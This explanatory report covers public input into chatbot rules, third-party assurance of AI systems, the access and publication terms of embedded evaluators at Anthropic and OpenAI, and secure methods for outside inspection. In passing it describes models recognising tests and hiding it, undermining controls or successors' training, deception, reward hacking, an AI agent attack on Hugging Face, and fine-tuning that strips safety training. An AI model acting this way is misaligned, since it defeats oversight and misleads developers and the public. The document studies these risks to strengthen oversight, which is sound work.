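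The number of groups is less certain than it may appear in a published report. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. For *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups from scratch using the final votes. The new number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 of 112 cases, and was higher in most of the others. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, and recommends that organisers do their own analysis once voting has closed.

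This problem probably affects small conversations most. Taiwan used Polis again in December 2024, to consult people on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online and that the software sorted them into five groups, averaging about 21 people each. The organisers used the results to guide a workshop, where the 44 participants could at least question the findings.

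Other researchers have criticised the calculation itself. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether the clustering suits a tool for deliberation. Filling in missing votes with averages is also a problem because so many votes are missing. The median conversation that Gelauff studied had 128 statements, but the median participant voted 25.5 times.

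The software also decides which statements people see. It shows a statement more often if it is new, if it divides the groups or if people have agreed with it. Other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements, so unpopular ideas soon become hard to find. Because of a bug, Polis showed statements at random between March 2025 and July 2026, so consultations in those months worked differently, possibly without the organisers knowing.

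Organisers had also written a median of 23 statements before voting opened. About half of the organisers whose policy on approving statements is known had set Polis to hide each new statement until they approved it. Participants do not learn whether the organiser accepted or rejected their statements. Small and colleagues want Polis to shift the power to set the agenda from organisers to participants, but it does so only as far as the organiser allows. Gelauff could study only conversations whose data organisers had published, and less open organisers may control more.

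A high score also doesn't mean that a statement is important. For example, nearly everyone might agree that the welfare office should be polite. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant, and that a useful method would look for agreement on the subjects that matter most to the discussion. Small and colleagues accept that Polis is poor at setting priorities, and have considered letting participants mark a statement as important to them. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary that used a different voting method than by the Polis summary.

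### Training a model on public input

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model learns by choosing between possible answers according to those principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model, which they believe is the first language model trained on principles from the public.

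They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants had to vote at least 30 times before adding a statement, a change to Polis that reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

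The software found two opinion groups. The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as instructions to a model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They set the minimum consensus score at 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

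The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Stereotyping in nine areas, such as disability | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

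The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, and the difference in harmlessness was barely significant. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The reduction in stereotyping is the clearest benefit. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On questions from political surveys, the public model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

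These tests do not measure whether the model followed the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle. The comparison also used only one model for each constitution, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the training of AI with law, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. The test was stricter than a simple majority, since a statement could not reach 0.723 unless roughly 72% or more of each group agreed with it. But there were only two groups, and a minority spread across both, or making up less than a quarter of one, could still be outvoted on every statement.

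The researchers also had more control over the agenda than is apparent from the vote totals. They wrote 21 starting statements and based seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. They think this made little difference because participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on. The researchers' moderation was probably more important. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is a sensible reason not to train a model on the statement, but removing it also prevented Anthropic from finding out how many people wanted it.

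### Public-input programmes since 2023

When Anthropic released its commercial Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from its public-input research to their constitution. The principle concerns being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The company chose which principle to add, and most of the constitution remained its own work.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, and in early 2024 announced a team to build on their ideas. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible answers to difficult questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, then made some changes where the two differed and declined others. In 2023 Meta held a forum with Stanford University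 in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public decide what a model should aim for and that experts write the detailed rules.

In the programmes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ran, each company chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaves, but not whether the company released it or what data it collected. The exercises still had an effect, since the Model Spec and Claude's constitution did change. A company that wanted to learn what else concerns people could ask a broader question. Small and colleagues suggest that a good opening question for Polis can be as general as "What problems are you facing?", as long as participants understand the setting.

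## On what terms do outside evaluators and auditors examine an AI system?

Unless a contract or law prevents it, an organisation that lets outsiders examine its AI system can decide which records they read, which staff they question and what they publish. The value of a favourable report depends on these terms, because even an honest examiner can miss a system's faults when shown only selected evidence.

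### Examining an ordinary system

Suppose a city council wants an outside opinion on the program that flags welfare applications, after a year of complaints. An audit of the error rate would not tell the council why the errors happen or whether the welfare office handles them well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a broader examination called assurance, a term from accounting. In the paper's account, audits concentrate on a system's results, usually take place after release, and look for violations. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, can take place at any point in its life, and aims to help the organisation improve. An audit can form part of assurance.

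The researchers want examiners from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An employee from another department would qualify, so this reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them. The council would do better to hire someone who works for neither the city nor the software company. The contract should specify which version of the program the examiner will study, which questions the examiner will answer, which records and people will be available, and who will receive the report. Because the city rents the program, the software company must also agree to open its records.

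The examiner starts by identifying the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities the system affects. A chart shows how much responsibility each role carries at each stage, from choosing the problem to solve to monitoring the system in use. In the city, the examiner would ask the welfare director why the office needs a score at all, and the software company's engineers how they chose the training data. The examiner also collects the data, source code, model and documentation, so the interviews are not the only evidence.

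The examiner then grades the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome. One topic is how well the system fits the organisation's existing work. The process grade is "lagging" if the team never considered how staff do the job today, and the outcome grade is "lagging" if the old way of working is better on every relevant point. The two grades can differ, because the city's team might have consulted every caseworker before buying the program and still have bought one that slows the office down. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues do not claim that a good process causes good results, and they treat each grade as incomplete evidence about the system's quality.

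The report ends with one of four overall grades. The examples from the invented city are illustrations.

| Overall grade | How the city's program might earn it |
|---|---|
| Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The software company refuses to show how the score treats old debts |
| Adequate access, but below baseline expectations | Nobody has measured how often flags are wrong |
| Baseline met, without evidence of best practice | The office measured errors once, before launch |
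| Best practice and state-of-the-art standards met | The office measures errors for each group every month and corrects the program |

The grade for inadequate access is useful because it lets examiners report a refusal of access as a finding. Financial auditors have a similar option, called a disclaimer of opinion, when they cannot get enough evidence. Without such a grade, an examiner who has seen half the records must either abandon the job or issue a grade that looks as reliable as any other. But the client will feel little pressure if it is the only reader, so the council should insist, before the work begins, that the grade be published.

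The other grades depend on what counts as the baseline. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues based theirs on published research and their own experience building systems, because existing standards are broad. They also weight all topics equally, but an examiner might reasonably think a system's errors matter more than its fit with office routines, especially when the system affects who gets money or housing.

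Two members of the team tried the framework on two real systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there, including three end users. They then showed the framework to six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that examiners need flexibility and that the timing of an examination matters.

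This evidence is thin. The researchers used the document tool to develop the matrix before applying it to the same tool, so a good fit was likely. The firm had already withdrawn the tool, so no recommendation could improve it. The interviewees at the housing agency included no one seeking housing, although affected communities are one of the framework's six roles. The six specialists judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, without using it themselves. The researchers call their tests exploratory and say that a proper test would take years and assign the framework to some organisations at random. They still offer more evidence than most, as a review they cite found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools offered no evidence of being usable or effective.

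### Why evaluators want to work inside AI companies

An examiner using the Carnegie Mellon framework expects to interview everyone responsible and read the code. Evaluators of the most capable AI models have usually had much less access. METR, a non-profit, grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC said it would need to test the final version and do its own additional training on the model before it could judge the risks reliably. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal. The companies had provided some non-public access and free computing credits, but had made no formal commitments.

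OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test for skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and for deception and attempts to escape oversight. OpenAI treats these tests as a supplement to its own evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong, also describes third-party assessment as a complement to a developer's internal work, useful for checking the developer's results and adding expertise the developer lacks.

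Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could do harm in that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this. Models may also recognise when somebody is testing them. Apollo cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as a failure that arose well before the final version.

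Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it stood to gain from the change. Its points about internal use and company procedures still hold, because an outsider given only a model cannot see either.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, calls only for them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, speak directly to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators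 should see or how they should report it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

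The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would have made it hard for anyone to speak to the evaluators in confidence. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If that rule had covered whole organisations, METR could not have made its current agreements with both companies.

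Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

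On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". A Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, describes the three tiers of access Anthropic is developing.

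Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in this tier that studies biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they can object publicly. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

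The tiers let Anthropic give more access as it comes to trust an evaluator. But a new evaluator, with no reputation to protect it, may most need a right to publish. SecureBio would risk its promotion to a higher tier if it annoyed Anthropic, even if Anthropic did not intend to punish criticism.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted text. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic encourages its employees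 to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but METR's only power over Anthropic is publicity. A bank's inspectors represent an authority that can impose penalties, and the bank cannot switch regulators if it dislikes their report.

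### What redaction does to a report

METR's two reports of 5 November came from an earlier project at Anthropic with looser limits on redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

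In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

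Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that details of the causes were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. The safety reason is serious, but secrecy also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

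The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contradicted Anthropic on an important point. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic therefore did not use its redaction rights to suppress unwelcome conclusions, although it withheld much of the evidence for them from readers.

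McCandlish described this project as separate from the embedded programme, so the reports do not test the narrower redaction rules that Anthropic accepted in October. In a statement in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promises that its report on the embedded work will describe the scope, access and other limits.

### OpenAI's four agreements

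In July and August 2026, OpenAI ran a pilot of closer work with two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. The pilot exposed weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised to give them some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. What each organisation receives depends on its task.

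Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the team's main question: whether models try to undermine the controls on them, or their own or their successors' alignment (their fit with what their developers intend). The team will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

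Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its publishing rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to leave this out unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found it in the logs. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

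METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. It will receive saved versions of the model from different points in the run, samples of the model's activity, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. According to OpenAI's announcement, METR also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors but have not settled its scope.

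Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it offers less independent scrutiny than the other three agreements.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Transluce's and Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

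| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much like Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; OpenAI can withhold some information | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
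| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment and resources | No fee; laptops and office space | Tools and computing power | No payment; computing power, devices and workspace |
| Evaluators' staff | Six people | Six people; OpenAI selects which of its employees they can meet | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
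| Right to publish | Without Anthropic's approval | Two reports; employees' statements need confirmation | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can object to redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Appeal to executives, then to a board committee; Transluce can disclose the effect of restrictions |

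### Transluce's terms in practice

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually clear account of the terms an evaluator has accepted. Transluce's staff will read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. They will also study selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), and can run some of their own tests on the available models.

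Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Publication gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests, and the agreement would be much weaker if Transluce had to keep refusals secret.

The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The public version will cover only released models, even if Transluce's most important results concern unreleased ones.

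Suppose Transluce finds 10 deceptive answers from a released model and 40 from an internal-only model, and OpenAI's tests caught eight of the first group but only 10 of the second. The public report could state that the tests caught 80% of the deceptive answers. The committee would also know that they caught only 25% on a model that OpenAI was already using. Transluce can reveal that OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. If that permission extends to the rule on internal-only models, readers would learn that something important was missing, but not what it was.

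The committee could question OpenAI's managers about the lower figure, which gives it part of the role of a forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. Outsiders could not tell whether it had questioned them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction directly to the committee, so OpenAI's managers do not make the final decision on every complaint. But the committee belongs to OpenAI, and Transluce cannot appeal to an outside body.

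The final report will describe the working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's access, independence and freedom to report openly. A shared standard lets readers compare evaluations done under different contracts. It also helps small evaluators negotiate, because they can refer to a norm that other evaluators accept.

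Readers would learn little about Transluce's terms from a single label such as "independent". Transluce takes no payment, which supports its independence, but OpenAI approves its staff. Transluce controls its own conclusions, but not what evidence it can publish. Readers can see these differences when each condition is described. AEF-1 is voluntary, so it cannot require a developer to offer better terms.

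### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" to which Altman had committed. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but Transluce also says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz adds that the pilots are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the main tasks that Anthropic listed for embedded evaluators.

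METR's agreement is narrower than METR wanted. In October, it said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR's work covers one training run, so it may not find problems in others.

Mother Jones makes a less convincing objection, that OpenAI can approve the members of an evaluation team. Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. The approval would seriously threaten independence if OpenAI used it to exclude known critics. Requiring OpenAI to give reasons for each rejection, and letting the evaluator publish them, would make such misuse easier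 to detect.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says that its procedures balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and that the field has not yet settled on standards. It intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce also hopes to build on the pilot, but says the details are not final. A pilot is a sensible way to test unfamiliar security arrangements, and it would be a fair first step towards Altman's promise if OpenAI set a date for fulfilling the rest. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement links the agreements to the White House Accord and does not mention the promise.

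### Employees who speak to evaluators

Access to documents is of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during outside safety work. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from being open with evaluators.

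All three criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. The published terms support his account of the gap between the promise and the agreements, though as a dismissed employee he has reason to be bitter.

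Whichever side is right in this dispute, an engineer who knows about a failure needs to know beforehand what he or she can tell an evaluator. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues gives a fairly clear answer. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can meet, and Apollo needs the company's confirmation to publish what they say without other proof. This protects OpenAI from one engineer's mistaken remark, but management may learn which statement came from which meeting, and a cautious employee may keep quiet. METR's October proposal for private interviews would reduce this risk, provided the company did not ask the evaluator for names.

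### Money and staff

Evaluators who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to keep the developer satisfied. METR avoids this by relying on donations and taking no pay for its work. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts access and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. At Anthropic it used most of the tokens for data analysis. Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI but accepts computing power, which is hard to avoid when only OpenAI can run the models.

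Even with donations, METR depends on the developers for the access its assessments require. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose that access, though its income would not change. Both companies also choose their evaluators, so even a well-funded evaluator may write its reports with the next invitation in mind. However, METR's criticism of the August risk report suggests that this has not silenced it.

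Commercial partners may not be independent of the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partner Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate models through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. It may depend less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would, because it has many other clients. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

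OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that may receive another offer is not a disinterested judge of a potential buyer's products.

The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time reading documents and to report only on the areas they have time to reach. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. METR's embedded work had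 only just begun, so neither was commenting on results.

AI can read much more than six people can, but using it introduces errors. The researchers from METR and Redwood who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A small team can do better by choosing a narrow question, as Apollo has done, and stating which questions it did not have time to answer.

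California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November agreements, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit allows the state to ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents, while OpenAI's evaluators, who work under voluntary arrangements, can only ask the company for access or publish the fact that it refused.

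## How can outsiders inspect material that a developer will not release?

METR's staff cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI lets Transluce publish only part of what it learns, because both companies want to protect trade secrets. The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because the questions stop being useful once a developer can train a model on them. Software and secure hardware can protect some of these secrets during a review, but the reviewer still has to take some things on trust.

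### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that reviewers' access limits the quality of their review. It borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how people built and use a system. The invented city's welfare program shows what each kind of access adds to a review.

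| Access | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer could learn about the welfare program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and read the outputs | Whether two invented applicants who differ only in being single parents get different results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | How close each applicant came to a flag |
| White-box | Weights and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | How the score combines the facts about an applicant |
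| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Whether the company knew that it flagged single parents more often, and where the pattern came from |

Black-box tests can find faults but cannot rule out others, because nobody can try every input. A chatbot's output filter may also hide a harmful answer that the model itself would give. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. A reviewer limited to questions can only collect suspicious answers, but one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the reviewer has much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are still imperfect.

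Fine-tuning a model, or training it further, can uncover abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have undone a model's safety training almost entirely with a small number of harmful examples. This matters for any model that thieves might steal or customers can retrain. Outside-the-box access helps reviewers find the causes of a model's problems. For example, a reviewer who learns that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training knows which biases to test for.

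*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum necessary. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks, and gives evidence about how the system itself behaves. That evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. With white-box access, testers can use "steering", changing a model's internal state while it runs, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

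In 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside tests of the leading models relied mainly on putting questions to the models and on a few published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access was still often black-box and at the developer's discretion. It gives tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, and pilots with METR and Apollo, as examples of deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get little information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

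The agreements of autumn 2026 mostly widened outside-the-box access, and none of their published terms offers evaluators a copy of the weights. After consulting 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that companies, evaluators and governments agree on what each level of access means, because labels alone can mislead readers.

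### Running a reviewer's code on the owner's data

Remote execution lets a reviewer study data without receiving a copy. The non-profit OpenMined has developed an open-source library, PySyft, for this purpose. Suppose an examiner wants to know how often the welfare program wrongly flags single parents, but the software company will not release the records of 10,000 applicants. The company stores the records on its own PySyft server and gives the examiner a mock table with the same columns but invented people. The examiner writes code that counts wrong flags and tests it on the mock table. After a company employee reads and approves the code, the server runs it on the real records and returns only the totals: 90 wrong flags among 600 single parents (15%) and 470 among 9,400 other applicants (5%).

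Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If the examiner asked for results by postcode and only one applicant lived in a particular postcode, the answer would reveal whether the office had flagged that person. To prevent this, the company can refuse to report on very small groups or add a little random noise to every total. Adding noise is called differential privacy, which *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists among the techniques OpenMined uses.

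EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could use PySyft to investigate a language model's unpublished training data. The project was meant to demonstrate the method more than to learn about the data. NIST is also using PySyft in a collaboration on AI evaluation. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, the main advantage is flexibility. A company that builds its own query service decides in advance which questions reviewers can ask, and can refuse others as too expensive. With PySyft, reviewers write their own questions, though the owner must still approve each one.

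The examiner has to trust that the company loaded the real records and did not alter the totals, because the company controls the server. The examiner can partly check this by asking about applicants whose cases they already know, such as members of the claimants' association who have shared their letters. The company also reads the examiner's code, so it knows what the examiner is looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially badly.

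### Bringing a model and its test together in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it, which reduces the need to trust whoever runs the computer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to test a model without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model.

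The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint, of the same kind that protects an audit trail. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one for the software that both sides agreed to use. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. If everything matches, each side uploads its material through an encrypted connection. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

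The two sides may also want to hide some of their code. Even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. In Trask and colleagues' solution, software inside the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out, so the other side can accept the code without reading it.

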